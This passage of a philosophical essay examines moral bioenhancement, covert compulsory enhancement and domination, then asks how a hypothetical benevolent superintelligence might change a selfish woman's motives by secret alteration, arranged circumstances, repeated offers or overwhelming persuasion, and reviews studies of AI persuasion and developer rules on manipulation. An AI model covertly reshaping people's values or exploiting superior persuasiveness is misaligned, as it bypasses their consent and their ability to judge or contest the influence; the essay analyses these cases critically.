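The condition about desires also matters for domination. Suppose a woman who is tired of quarrelling with her husband asks her doctor for something to make her agree with him. Nobody has forced her, but the drug gives her husband more power over her and makes her less likely to object to it. Sparrow's exception for self-medication should not cover her, because her earlier self has put her later self under someone else's power.

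### From an offer to an order

Persson and Savulescu originally thought that safe moral enhancement should be obligatory. In *The duty to be morally enhanced* (2017), they argue that people have a duty to try to develop and apply safe, cost-effective means, including drugs and genetic methods, of making themselves more likely to do what they ought to do. Having a duty does not mean that the state may enforce it. For example, people have a duty to thank those who help them, but the state doesn't force them to. According to Rakić and Ćirković (2016), in *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement*, Persson and Savulescu no longer advocate compulsion in their recent work but have not opposed it, and this indirectly helps illiberal politics.

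Vojin Rakić, a bioethicist at the University of Belgrade, wants moral bioenhancement to be entirely voluntary. In *Voluntary moral enhancement and the survival-at-any-cost bias* (2014), he agrees with Persson and Savulescu that knowledge isn't enough, because people often fail to do what they believe is right. But he and the astronomer Milan Ćirković argue that freedom is an essential part of being human, so a state that imposed enhancement would already inflict some of the harm it meant to prevent. They also fear that better surveillance and new forms of mind control could make a future totalitarian state much more stable than past ones. They propose that any acceptable enhancement should encourage people to think further ahead and respect one another's liberty.

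Persson and Savulescu objected that Rakić ignores how far freedom is a matter of degree. Rakić (2017), in *Moral Bioenhancement and Free Will*, replies that political freedom has degrees but that free will has a threshold, so a person either has it or lacks it. On his view, compulsory enhancement deprives people of what they experience as free will even if it blocks only a few acts, because the manipulation comes from outside. This is hard to believe, since a man who cannot refuse a drink may still choose his friends and his job freely. But Rakić doesn't need this claim to object to compulsory enhancement, because a government can wrong people by tampering with their motives even if most of their choices remain free.

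Rakić's remarks on the God Machine are more persuasive. Savulescu and Persson allow that people might connect themselves to it voluntarily, but Rakić points out that they could never disconnect. Only the initial act would be voluntary, and he notes that many people in history have been misled into embracing totalitarian ideologies. Someone misled about the effects of a daily pill, by contrast, can stop taking it.

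The voluntary programme Rakić defends would miss the people most likely to cause Ultimate Harm. Rakić and Ćirković say that preventing attacks with germs made in secret laboratories seems to require a drastic expansion of surveillance. Supporters of compulsory enhancement could reply that one injection would intrude less than lifelong surveillance. But both policies threaten freedom in Pettit's sense unless the people subject to them can control the officials in charge.

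### A programme that nobody knows about

In *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert*, Parker Crutchfield (2018) argues that if moral bioenhancement is compulsory, the state should enhance people without telling them. He assumes for the sake of argument that moral bioenhancement is safe, effective and necessary to prevent Ultimate Harm. Because a compulsory programme would protect whole populations, he classes it as public health and judges it by the standards of public health ethics. Those standards permit restrictions that would be wrong in ordinary medicine, such as confining a patient because he is infectious.

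Crutchfield imagines children receiving the enhancement with their vaccinations. Neither they nor their parents know about it, and nothing appears in their medical records. Other possible routes are the water supply and the ventilation of public buildings. Nobody can refuse an enhancement they don't know about, so more people receive it and the risk of catastrophe falls further. The government doesn't have to fine or imprison anyone for refusing. Rich people cannot avoid the enhancement by paying a fine, and nobody suffers from knowing that the state has altered them against their will. Crutchfield concedes that an open programme does better on transparency and solidarity, and that discovery of the secret might destabilise society. He thinks that utility, liberty, equality and fairness matter more, and that the deception is "more akin to a little white lie" compared with the risk of being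 honest.

He also claims that secrecy is better for autonomy. On the account he uses, an autonomous person is independent of outside manipulation and embraces her desires and values as her own. He points out that people's judgements constantly depend on influences they don't notice. In one experiment, people who found a dime in a phone booth were much more likely to post a stray letter. In another, people were less likely to help an injured man when a loud motor was running. If a moral drug works like these influences, he argues, it poses no special threat to independence, and if it does threaten independence, it does so whether or not people know about it. Secrecy makes it easier for people to embrace their new motives, because they have no reason to suspect that someone else produced them.

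The dime is a poor comparison because an experimenter who leaves one in a phone booth affects a single choice for a few minutes, whereas Crutchfield's programme would deliberately and permanently change people's characters. His argument about embracing one's motives is also weak. He grants that the new capacities would not in fact be people's own, and secrecy would prevent people from reflecting on the origins of their motives, as DeGrazia's test requires.

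Crutchfield is also wrong to count the absence of fines and prison sentences as a gain in liberty. The government would not need to punish refusal because it would have made refusal impossible. By the same reasoning, a burglar who robs a family while they sleep shows more respect for their liberty than one who wakes and threatens them.

An open compulsory programme also lacks consent, but it leaves people several ways to object. Parents can refuse and accept the penalty, sue the government, emigrate, or vote for a party that promises to end the programme. A patient who feels strange after the injection can ask her doctor whether it is the cause. Crutchfield doubts that the balance between secret and open programmes would change drastically even if ten per cent of recipients suffered a terrible side effect. But in a secret programme, neither those people nor their doctors would know what had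 made them ill.

Crutchfield says that any inequality between the people who run the programme and those who receive it comes from compulsion, so secrecy makes it no worse. On Pettit's account secrecy makes it much worse, because people cannot control a power they don't know about, whereas Pettit's slave knows that he has a master. Crutchfield also says that a government need not run the programme, so a private group that voters could not remove might end up deciding everyone's motives.

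Covert enhancement also conflicts with the public health frameworks that Crutchfield relies on. The bioethicist Ross Upshur includes transparency among the principles a public health programme must meet, and James Childress and his colleagues require officials to justify any infringement of liberty publicly. Crutchfield lists public justification as a condition, but when he compares covert and open programmes he lets other values outweigh openness. A secret programme cannot meet this condition, however much good it does. The philosopher Alexander Zambrano objected that a covert programme fails the conditions for permissible restrictions on liberty and undermines autonomy more than an open one would. Crutchfield (2019), in *It is better to be ignorant of our moral enhancement*, rejects both objections.

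In his 2018 article, Crutchfield defends only the conditional claim that *if* moral bioenhancement should be compulsory, it should be secret. He says that anyone who finds secret enhancement intolerable can conclude instead that compulsory enhancement is wrong. In *Moral Enhancement and the Public Good* (2021), he argues that moral bioenhancement should be both compulsory and secret. Opponents of compulsion can't use his conditional claim against it if secret compulsion is worse than open compulsion, because a supporter could then defend an open programme, with its fines and court cases.

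### Laws, assemblies and permanent bans

Persson and Savulescu compare the God Machine to the laws of a decent state. Pettit would accept part of this comparison, since he thinks law does not necessarily dominate people, because citizens can share control over the laws and contest them, whereas a slave has no control over his master. The comparison therefore helps Persson and Savulescu only if citizens could control the machine. Harris had asked how anyone would regulate, challenge or review it, as people can review a government in a liberal democracy.

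Persson and Savulescu suggest that a democratically elected assembly could review the machine regularly. If people began to commit a borderline kind of act often, the case for preventing it would grow stronger. But nobody could change two of the machine's lists. A black list would name acts it must always prevent, such as killing and torturing innocent people without their consent, and a white list would name acts it must always allow. If members of the assembly were about to remove an act from either list, the machine would interfere with their decision.

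Persson and Savulescu admit that this limits democracy, but reply that democracy is fallible, since the Germans elected Hitler in 1933. That isn't quite right, because Hitler's party had won about a third of the vote in the last free election, and President Hindenburg appointed him chancellor on the advice of politicians who expected to control him. The episode is at least as good a warning against trusting someone with great power.

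The permanent lists reopen the question of whether the machine would dominate people, which the assembly was supposed to settle. Law need not dominate people, because they can control it, but on the gravest matters the machine would control the assembly. Many constitutions also contain rules that legislators cannot repeal. Germany's, for example, forbids any amendment that would abolish the protection of human dignity. If the German parliament passed such an amendment, judges would strike it down in public, and people could criticise them for it. The machine would instead change the minds of assembly members without their noticing, and they would believe that the debate had persuaded them.

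Someone would also have to decide what the lists mean. For example, they would have to settle whether a doctor kills an innocent person without her consent when he switches off an unconscious patient's ventilator, and whether a pilot does so when he shoots down a hijacked airliner before it hits a city. If the machine's builders decided wrongly, the assembly could not correct them whenever the machine classified the correction as a forbidden change to the list. People would then live under the judgement of builders who might have died generations earlier.

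The white list does protect people. If it included religious worship, a majority that hated some religion could not use the machine to suppress it. Those who control the machine dominate others less if they can't remove the limits on their own power. But the list protects people only as long as nobody can alter it, which also means that nobody can correct a mistake in it. Persson and Savulescu therefore have to trust either the assembly, which might abuse the machine, or the builders, whom nobody could overrule. Many people would trust the builders with a ban on torturing children. They should be much more reluctant to trust them with a ban on killing, because people disagree about so many cases of killing.

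Rakić and Ćirković think elections would not remove the problem. A government that controlled the machine might be politically legitimate, but it would still be repressive, because it would decide what people are allowed to will. They call the device a "police machine". Persson and Savulescu ask why people who believe in an all-knowing and all-powerful God should find the machine so disturbing. Rakić and Ćirković answer that the God of the Jewish, Christian and Islamic traditions leaves people free to sin. Believers also don't think that an assembly controls God, whereas one could control the machine.

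Danaher argues that moral enhancement may even increase political freedom. This could easily happen in one sense, because other people would suffer less interference if officials, employers and husbands were less inclined to bully them. Pettit would say they had merely acquired kinder masters. Enhancement would increase freedom in his sense only if fairer people also built and supported courts, trade unions and newspapers through which the weak could hold the strong to account. They might well do so, and a treatment people chose for themselves could help. Danaher's claim is much less plausible if a small group chooses the treatment for everyone else, since that group would gain a new power over people while making them better.

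### Who would enhance the enhancers

A compulsory programme would need people to design, approve and run it, and they would have the same moral faults as everyone else. Sparrow calls this the bootstrapping problem and says Persson and Savulescu acknowledged it in an earlier paper but did not address it. He asks why humanity should be trusted with a technology for changing people's motives if it can't be trusted with the technology it already has.

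The problem is especially awkward for a democracy. Persson and Savulescu (2012), in *Moral Enhancement as a Possible Way Out*, argue that liberal democracies can stop the climate from deteriorating only if their citizens are morally enhanced to care enough about future generations and people in other countries. But those citizens would first have to vote for the enhancement. Voters who reject a fuel tax that would help their grandchildren seem unlikely to accept a drug for their grandchildren's sake.

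People in power might also want citizens to be docile rather than virtuous. Sparrow points out that a technology for changing motives could achieve this, and that making people docile is probably easier than getting them to act for the right reasons. Evidence on citalopram gives his worry some support, since volunteers who took it became more willing to accept unfair offers, which a government could describe as an increase in patience.

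Claims about who is morally superior could be dangerous even if no drug worked. Sparrow expects that once a science of moral bioenhancement exists, dictators and oligarchs will say it proves they deserve to rule. Researchers who want a particular result tend to find it, and because people disagree about what counts as being more moral, a fraudulent result would be hard to refute. If some citizens really were measurably more moral, others might propose giving them extra votes, much as Plato thought those with the best moral judgement should rule. Sparrow's *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement* also examines what moral enhancement would mean for equality. Crutchfield replies that a secret programme would treat everyone equally, but this equality would hold only among the people who receive the enhancement.

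Sparrow concludes that nobody should trust governments with this power until there are stronger democratic institutions, effective regulation within and between countries, and educated citizens who respect one another's rights and can resist demagogues. He thinks a society with all of these would probably not need moral enhancement, because it could deal with war and climate change politically. He blames these dangers mainly on economic and political inequality, and argues that removing the incentives for selfish and short-sighted behaviour would do more good than any drug.

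The first half of this argument is stronger than the second. Societies are often good at one task and bad at another. Many countries regulate medicines fairly honestly but have failed for decades to cut their emissions enough, so a country might be able to run a moral enhancement programme safely and still need one. Such a country could at least be trusted to offer a drug to volunteers. It is less clear that it could be trusted to force the drug on everyone, because medical regulators mostly decide what patients may take, and patients can usually refuse.

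Moral education seems to have a bootstrapping problem too, since parents and teachers try to make children better without being moral saints themselves. A commenter called Owen makes this point in reply to *Moral enhancement won't work for the very reason it is claimed to be desirable* (2014), an Oxford Uehiro Centre blog post on the same problem. Owen accepts that fallible people should therefore not directly impose values on others, and suggests looking for more indirect ways to improve society. Few parents could follow this advice, because children sometimes need direct correction, such as when they bite.

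Flawed teachers can still produce pupils better than themselves, because pupils can correct what they were taught. Sparrow's contrast between addressing someone as an equal and treating them as an object is most useful here. A drug allows the same kind of correction if people know about it, can stop taking it and can still judge its effects. If it is secret or permanent, or dulls their judgement, the designers' mistakes may last much longer, because the people best placed to notice them would be those the drug had changed.

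The bootstrapping problem is also less serious for some faults than for others. Smokers sometimes vote for a ban on smoking in public because they want to quit and know their self-control is weak. Citizens with poor self-control could likewise support a drug to improve it. Prejudice is harder to treat this way, because the people choosing the drug would be those who care too little about foreigners, and they seldom see that as a weakness. Crutchfield suggests that the administrators of a secret programme might take the enhancement themselves, which could strengthen their motivation to keep the secret. It might also make them want to confess, and someone unenhanced would first have to choose the administrators, the drug and the dose.

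## Consent and endorsement when a superintelligence is the enhancer

The officials who ran Crutchfield's secret programme would have the same moral faults as everyone else. A superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every intellectual ability, might do better because it could understand morality and human psychology better than any committee. The philosophers who defended moral drugs were mostly thinking of medicines that people choose, so applying their arguments to a superintelligence requires inference.

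The defence of moral bioenhancement relies on three features of medicine that people choose to take. First, the person seeks the change, as Smith does in Douglas's example when he takes a pill. Second, the drug influences the person only modestly. Volunteers given citalopram, for instance, still decided for themselves how many shocks to give. Third, the person would endorse the change on reflection, as the man in DeGrazia's example does when he welcomes whatever made him more willing to help.

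A request for the drug and later endorsement of it are reassuring partly because the drug's maker does not control them. A chemist can make a pill for bad temper but cannot make Smith want it, or control what Smith and his wife think of it a year later. If it makes him dull instead of patient, one of them will probably notice. Their opinions are therefore independent evidence about the pill.

A superintelligence could produce Smith's request for enhancement, the effect of the treatment and his endorsement of it afterwards. It might have talked to him every evening for a year before he asked for the pill. It could design a treatment of any strength, or a hundred weak ones in a row, and ensure that he was pleased with the result. His consent and satisfaction might still be warranted, but other people should give them little weight, as they would an audit by a firm that the audited company owns.

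### Manipulation arguments

Philosophers already use cases of secretly engineered motives to argue against compatibilism. In his 2001 book *Living Without Free Will*, the American philosopher Derk Pereboom describes four versions of a murder. In each, Professor Plum kills White for selfish reasons. He wants to do it, approves of wanting to, feels no compulsion, and would have held back if he had seen strong enough reasons to. He therefore meets the conditions that compatibilists usually set for free action. The versions differ in how he came to reason as he does:

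1. Neuroscientists control his thinking from moment to moment with a remote device.
2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly, and have not interfered since.
3. His family and community trained him to reason selfishly when he was too young to resist.
4. He had an ordinary upbringing, but determinism is true, so causes from before his birth led to the murder.

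Most people think Plum is not responsible when neuroscientists control his thinking. Pereboom argues that no difference between one version of the case and the next is large enough to make Plum responsible, so he is not responsible in the ordinary version either. Pereboom's explanation is that in every version, causes beyond Plum's control determine what he does. If that is right, compatibilism is false.

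Alfred Mele's zygote argument, in his 2006 book *Free Will and Luck*, involves a designer who never interferes with a person after creating him. In a deterministic universe, a goddess called Diana knows every fact and every law of nature. She assembles a zygote atom by atom so that it will grow into Ernie, a rational and self-controlled man who, thirty years later, will think carefully and decide to do exactly what she wanted. If Ernie is not free, it is hard to see why anyone else in that universe would be, since the only difference is that other people's zygotes formed without a plan. Mele presents the argument without endorsing its conclusion.

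One compatibilist reply, from Michael McKenna, reads Pereboom's cases in the opposite direction. It is at least an open question whether the ordinary Plum is responsible, so if nothing important separates the cases, it is also an open question whether the Plum manipulated by remote device is responsible. A compatibilist who replies this way may have to accept that people can be responsible for what manipulators lead them to do. That is easier to accept because holding Plum responsible does not excuse the neuroscientists, who have wronged him as well as White.

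Other compatibilists look for a difference between manipulation and ordinary causes. Mele himself thinks a person's history can matter. In his example, manipulators replace the values of Sally, a kind woman, with those of a ruthless killer overnight, bypassing her ability to control her own mental life. She kills someone the next day, and Mele denies that she is responsible. A compatibilist can agree and still think Ernie is free, because Ernie had no earlier values for Diana to override. By the same reasoning, a killer who woke up with Sally's old values would deserve little credit for his first kind acts, and sudden moral enhancement would be such a change.

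Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias argue that manipulation differs from ordinary causation in how firmly the cause is tied to its effect. If Plum had met an old friend on the way to White's house, an ordinary chain of causes might not have led him to kill White, but the neuroscientists would have adjusted their signals so that he still did. On this view, their intention explains the killing better than anything in Plum does. This reply seems to apply especially well to a superintelligence, which could foresee such a meeting and plan around it.

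### Endorsement that the enhancer has produced

DeGrazia's third condition for free action excludes influences that a person would find alienating on reflection, so the hypnotist's devoted employee does not act freely if she would be angry to learn of the hypnosis. But suppose that a superintelligence gives someone a new motive and also changes what she would find alienating, so that on reflection she decides a wiser being has done her a favour. Her action meets the condition trivially, because the enhancer supplied the judgement that was supposed to test its work. The condition is easier to satisfy when the manipulation is more thorough, since her action would not meet it if a clumsier manipulator had changed her motive but left her able to resent the change.

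DeGrazia could insist that the reflection be careful and well informed, but this would not be enough. The superintelligence could leave the enhanced person's reasoning intact and tell her everything it had done. If she now cares more about being good than about how she became good, she can reason perfectly and still approve of the enhancement.

An obvious fix is to judge the influence by the standards the person held before it. The hypnotised employee and the woman with engineered gratitude would then count as manipulated if their earlier selves would have objected. But this fix may also rule out real moral growth. Imagine that Gerald grew up despising people of another religion and thinking that anyone who befriended them had become weak. He breaks his hip, spends six weeks in a ward next to a man of that religion, and comes to like him. By Gerald's earlier standards the friendship corrupted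 him, so his new tolerance would not count as his own, even though most people would say that he had learned something.

The repair works better if it relies only on Gerald's standards for how people should change their minds, not on his opinion of where he ended up. He always accepted that one can learn about people by spending time with them. However, some people have bad standards. Erler's sect member presumably thought that listening to outsiders was a sin, so a test based on his standards would rule out the two weeks of conversation that freed him. The docile Ruth, whose parents chose her genes, trusts anyone who seems to know best, so the same test would let a superintelligence do whatever it liked with her.

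If a change must be acceptable by the standards a person held before it, we also have to decide which earlier standards count. A woman might give away 1 per cent of her income and think that giving 20 per cent would be mad. If a superintelligence raises the figure by one percentage point a month, and her idea of a reasonable amount rises with it, she would approve each step by the standards she held the month before. After nineteen months she would be giving 20 per cent, which she would have refused at the start. Judging month by month therefore allows the whole change, but judging by her original standards would also condemn anyone who became generous gradually over a lifetime.

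Another approach is to ask whether she can check the change against something the enhancer does not control. If a treatment wears off, she could take it for a month, stop for a month, and decide with memories of both. She could also ask friends whom nobody had altered. This approach allows Gerald's change, since the man in the next bed did not control what else Gerald read or whom he talked to after he went home. But it rules out permanent alterations, including some she might have been glad of. It would also give little protection if the superintelligence chose what she read and heard during the month off, or had influenced her friends.

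### Four ways to make a selfish woman generous

Suppose that Irene earns far more than she spends but gives nothing away. She has told her brother, who cannot afford to heat his flat, that his troubles are his own fault. A superintelligence wants her to become generous, and we will assume that she should. The debate over using drugs for moral enhancement suggests judging the superintelligence's methods by what options they leave open to her, whether she responds to reasons, whether her generosity is authentic, and whether she consents.

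A superintelligence could alter Irene's selfish motives while she sleeps, along with her opinion of the alteration. In the morning she pays her brother's heating bill because he is cold. Nothing would have stopped her from refusing, and her motives respond to reasons better than they did the day before. Someone who met her that week might find nothing wrong. But nobody gave her a reason to change or a chance to say no, and the alteration itself produced her gratitude for it. Views of authenticity differ on this case. Erler would see little in her selfishness worth preserving, while people who think a character must come from a person's own choices would say her generosity is the superintelligence's work.

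A less direct method is to rearrange her surroundings. The superintelligence might influence which news stories reach her, seat her beside a talkative widow on the train, and get her brother to write on a day when she is in a good mood. It tells no lies and leaves all her options open. Irene responds to real needs, since the widow really is poor, and she would describe her change much as Gerald describes his. The difference is that the superintelligence chose her experiences for their effect. The pink paint in naval cells acted on every prisoner alike, and it might not have worked. A superintelligence could predict Irene's reaction to thousands of possible train journeys and arrange one that would succeed. She has not consented, and she cannot object to an influence she does not know about.

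The superintelligence could instead offer Irene a drug, describe its effects honestly, and accept a refusal. If the drug also wears off within a day, this is Smith's case, except that a more capable chemist makes the drug. Irene might accept because she is lonely and suspects that her meanness is partly why. That is a good enough reason, and her generosity would be authentic on DeGrazia's account.

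The freedom to refuse protects a person less if the superintelligence keeps asking. Suppose each way of presenting the offer has a 10 per cent chance of persuading her, and her responses are independent of one another. After twenty attempts, the chance that she has accepted at least once is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent, even though she was free to say no each time. To respect her refusal, the superintelligence would have to stop after one or two attempts, and not time the offer for when she is vulnerable, such as the evening after a funeral.

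Finally, it could argue with her. It might point out that her brother lost his job because the factory closed, and ask what she would have expected from him if her shops had failed. She can answer back, hang up or consult a friend. Harris and Sparrow both recommend changing people this way. When the speaker is human, argument does best on every test, because Irene gets reasons, weighs them by standards she already has, and agrees to hear more by continuing the conversation.

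### When the speaker is too persuasive

Argument is a legitimate way to change someone's moral views because it usually works better when the reasons are good. A listener can spot a weak step, remember a counterexample, or take time to think it over. If a superintelligence could persuade someone of almost anything, their agreement would be very weak evidence that they ought to agree.

If a superintelligence can convince people of almost anything, being convinced by it is little evidence that its conclusion is true. Suppose, using invented figures, that Irene begins by thinking it as likely as not that she owes her brother help. A skilled human advocate would convince her 30 per cent of the time if his conclusion were true and 15 per cent of the time if it were false. If he convinces her, the probability that he is right rises from 50 to about 67 per cent. A superintelligence might convince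 her 99 per cent of the time if its conclusion were true and 98 per cent if it were false. If it convinces her, the probability rises only to about 50.3 per cent. She may feel much surer, but she has learned almost nothing except what the superintelligence wanted her to think.

The superintelligence could persuade her without lying or exploiting her fears. There may be fifty true considerations for helping a brother like hers and fifty against, and it could pick the dozen that would move her and present them in the best order. If she asked for the other side, it would know how to make that sound weak. If it could have made her *more* selfish that evening had it wanted to, the outcome depended on its aim and hardly at all on the reasons.

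She might still have good reason to believe the superintelligence if she knew that it argued only for conclusions it had good grounds to accept. She would then be trusting an honest expert, as most people trust physicists about the age of the universe. This is a sensible way to form beliefs, but argument was supposed to have the advantage over a drug of letting her see for herself why she should help.

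As Sparrow describes it, argument between equals can also change the speaker's mind. A father who reasons with his daughter may learn that the boy she mocked had provoked her. A superintelligence that had predicted the whole conversation might learn nothing from Irene, and its questions would be a technique for persuading her. It would treat her as an equal only if something she said could make it give up its plan.

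### How persuasive AI already is

Present AI systems are far from irresistible, but in text conversations they are now more persuasive than human experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., first released June 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the experiments on attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes. They were not told which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

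The human debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Change they produced, compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
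| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement of about one point was not statistically significant. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with the control group, and talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

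Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of the AI's advantage to the amount of information it delivered. The AI replied within a second with messages averaging 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

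The AI won by offering more facts and arguments, but inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. People who heard more inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. These findings are correlations, since the researchers did not vary accuracy directly, but they make the AI's success less clearly good news for anyone who thinks people should change their minds for reasons. They suggest that even at present levels of skill, agreement after such a conversation is weaker evidence of truth than the listener supposes.

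The experiments also show how far these systems are from the imagined superintelligence. Among people who opposed the statement at first, only 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with between 24 and 34 per cent for the human groups. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. The effect on donations had disappeared within about four and a half months. Participants were also paid to sit through a conversation with a stranger, which few people do in ordinary life.

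The human-speed result suggests that an AI could leave people more room to judge by writing briefly and slowly. This might not help against a superintelligence, which could need only one sentence to persuade Irene if it knew her well enough to choose the right one.

### AI advice on moral questions

Opinions about policy are different from moral character. A few smaller experiments have tested whether chatbots can change moral judgements. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each person then discussed some of the cases with a chatbot instructed to push their rating towards the other side of the scale, and others with a chatbot that kept to non-moral topics.

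Harsh judgements softened from an average of 7.5 to 7.0, then to 6.8 two weeks later. Among the 26 people who made any lenient judgements, those judgements became stricter, rising from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. Ratings of the other cases hardly changed. Participants found the two chatbots about equally convincing and likeable, so the researchers infer that the influence went unnoticed.

The study comes close to testing whether a speaker could have pushed the other way, because the same chatbot made people stricter or more lenient according to its instructions. But the direction of the push always depended on the first rating, and extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people repeat them. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation, but an experiment that chose the direction at random would be more convincing. The study also measured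 only changes in judgement about a few short stories, which is much less than a change in someone's values.

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) investigated why people follow such advice. They distinguish deferring to an adviser from being convinced by the adviser's reasons, and think that moral deference stunts a person's understanding. Their dilemmas, like Irene's, set self-interest against consideration for others. In one, a person has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online.

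In an experiment with 189 people, advice to act selfishly or unselfishly moved answers in the recommended direction, whether it was attributed to ChatGPT or to a philosopher with a doctorate. In another experiment, with 490 people, half the participants first received useless advice, such as trying interpretive dance and buying potted plants to deal with lazy colleagues. They trusted the adviser much less than the other participants did, but its later advice about a laptop or a used car influenced them just as much.

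The last experiment, with 663 people, varied the reasons given for the selfish option. A recommendation with sensible reasons persuaded people no more than one that only restated the dilemma. Absurd reasons, such as that laptops are sentient and resent a low price, pushed people away from that option. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and then defer to it.

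If this is right, giving reasons protects people less than Harris and Sparrow suppose, because listeners may use the reasons only as a sign that the speaker is not talking nonsense. However, participants who read a recommendation without reasons may have supplied the reason themselves, since the case for selling the laptop at a higher price is obvious and the neutral description mentioned the $300. The result would be more worrying if it held for a dilemma in which the best reasons were hard to think of.

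Giving reasons did increase conformity in an experiment at the Neuroscience Laboratory of Sberbank, a Russian bank. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) divided 165 people into groups that answered moral dilemmas alone, after hearing several actors agree on an unusual answer, or after hearing a supposed AI give it. The AI was a set of recordings in a robotic voice. On an index where lower numbers mean more conformity, people scored 1.12 with the actors, 1.23 when the AI added a sentence or two of philosophical justification, and 1.56 when it only gave its answer. The groups were small, and the justifications may have worked by making the AI sound intelligent, so the result does not show that participants weighed the reasons.

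People's distrust of AI also seems to offer little protection against its influence. In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, participants generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones but still tended to shift their judgements towards the AI's advice.

### Artificial moral advisers

Some philosophers want to use AI for moral enhancement, often as an alternative to drugs. In 2018 Julian Savulescu, who proposed the God Machine, and Alberto Giubilini described an "artificial moral advisor". It would gather the relevant facts, reason consistently and impartially, and advise users according to their own principles. Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers later proposed a Socratic assistant, which would question people about their reasoning and leave the conclusion to them.

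Berber (2025), in *AI-Aided Moral Enhancement*, calls all such proposals speculative because she knows of no tool built specifically for moral enhancement. She sorts them into systems that decide for the user, systems that apply the user's values, and systems that help the user reason without fixed values. She compares how well they work, respect autonomy (which for her includes freedom from manipulation), and let people develop their own moral skills. No type does well on all three criteria, so she recommends developing several.

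Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser avoids the problem of engineered endorsement by taking its standards from the user, but this has the same drawback as judging a change by a person's earlier standards. If Irene told it that people should look after themselves, it might help her to be selfish more consistently. It could improve her morally only if she already held some principle, such as loyalty to family, that her conduct violated. The Socratic assistant could do so without one, but a superintelligence could steer her by its choice of questions as easily as by argument. Both designs are more attractive when the AI is not much cleverer than the person using it.

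### What developers tell their systems

AI companies have begun to publish rules on how their models may influence people. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, released on 21 January 2026 to replace a much shorter list of principles from 2023 (Fortune, 2026), sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. The document defines manipulation as influencing people through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency", which is close to Harris's later objection to moral drugs. Claude may change people's minds by sharing evidence, giving demonstrations or good arguments, and appealing to emotions where this is accurate and relevant. It may not exploit psychological weaknesses or pursue hidden agendas.

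Another rule is that Claude should protect people's ability to reason for themselves by offering balanced views and being wary of promoting its own. Anthropic explains that because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its opinions could affect society far more than one person doing the same. In the 2025 versions of its equivalent document, the Model Spec, OpenAI also told its models not to pursue an agenda of their own by steering users.

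Neither company wrote its rules with Irene in mind, but Anthropic's would rule out altering her motives in her sleep, which bypasses her reason, and secretly rearranging her surroundings, which depends on a hidden agenda. They would allow a superintelligence to persuade her with true premises and valid reasoning, which Anthropic calls legitimate means, even if it could have convinced her of the opposite. Only the rule about independent thinking would restrain it, and that rule calls for wariness and balance without setting a limit. Anthropic also hopes that, where Claude sees further than people do, "it can help us see better, too". An AI that did this for Irene would be morally enhancing her, and whether it respected her would depend on how much room it left her to disagree.

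The rules on honesty and manipulation cover what Claude asserts on its own behalf. A user can ask for a one-sided essay, and a business that builds on Claude can turn off balanced perspectives for uses such as debate practice. Requests to help persuade third parties fall under separate rules about harm. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the researchers instructed AI systems to persuade. Claude models were among the systems that argued for assigned policies, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the charitable donations.

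Anthropic admits that training is imperfect and that Claude may not always behave as the document intends. When Anthropic announced research on how AI can weaken users' control over their lives, it also warned that some conversations may leave people less able to make "authentic value judgments", though it said that AI's influence is helpful in the vast majority of cases. Users cannot easily tell which kind of conversation they are having. The people in Hong Kong found the chatbot that changed their moral judgements no more convincing than the one that did not.

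## Whether a benevolent superintelligence would leave people free

Sparrow thinks that Irene and everyone else would lose their freedom to a superintelligence even if it always kept to rules like Anthropic's. It might never alter Irene in her sleep or arrange her train journeys, stop arguing when she had heard enough, and also cure diseases and prevent wars. Sparrow's objection, made in 2023, is that it would still dominate people in Pettit's sense, because it would have a power to interfere with them that they did not control. He had earlier made the same objection to the God Machine.

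Sparrow was answering people who fear superintelligence but think the solution is to make it care about human welfare. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, quotes Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, who welcomed the idea because a family pet is always looked after. Sparrow replies that even a kind owner's pet is free to roam the house only as long as the owner allows it.

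Morgan Luck, a philosopher at Charles Sturt University in Australia, sets out Sparrow's argument before attacking it:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. If they should not want anything to dominate them, they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.
4. So they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

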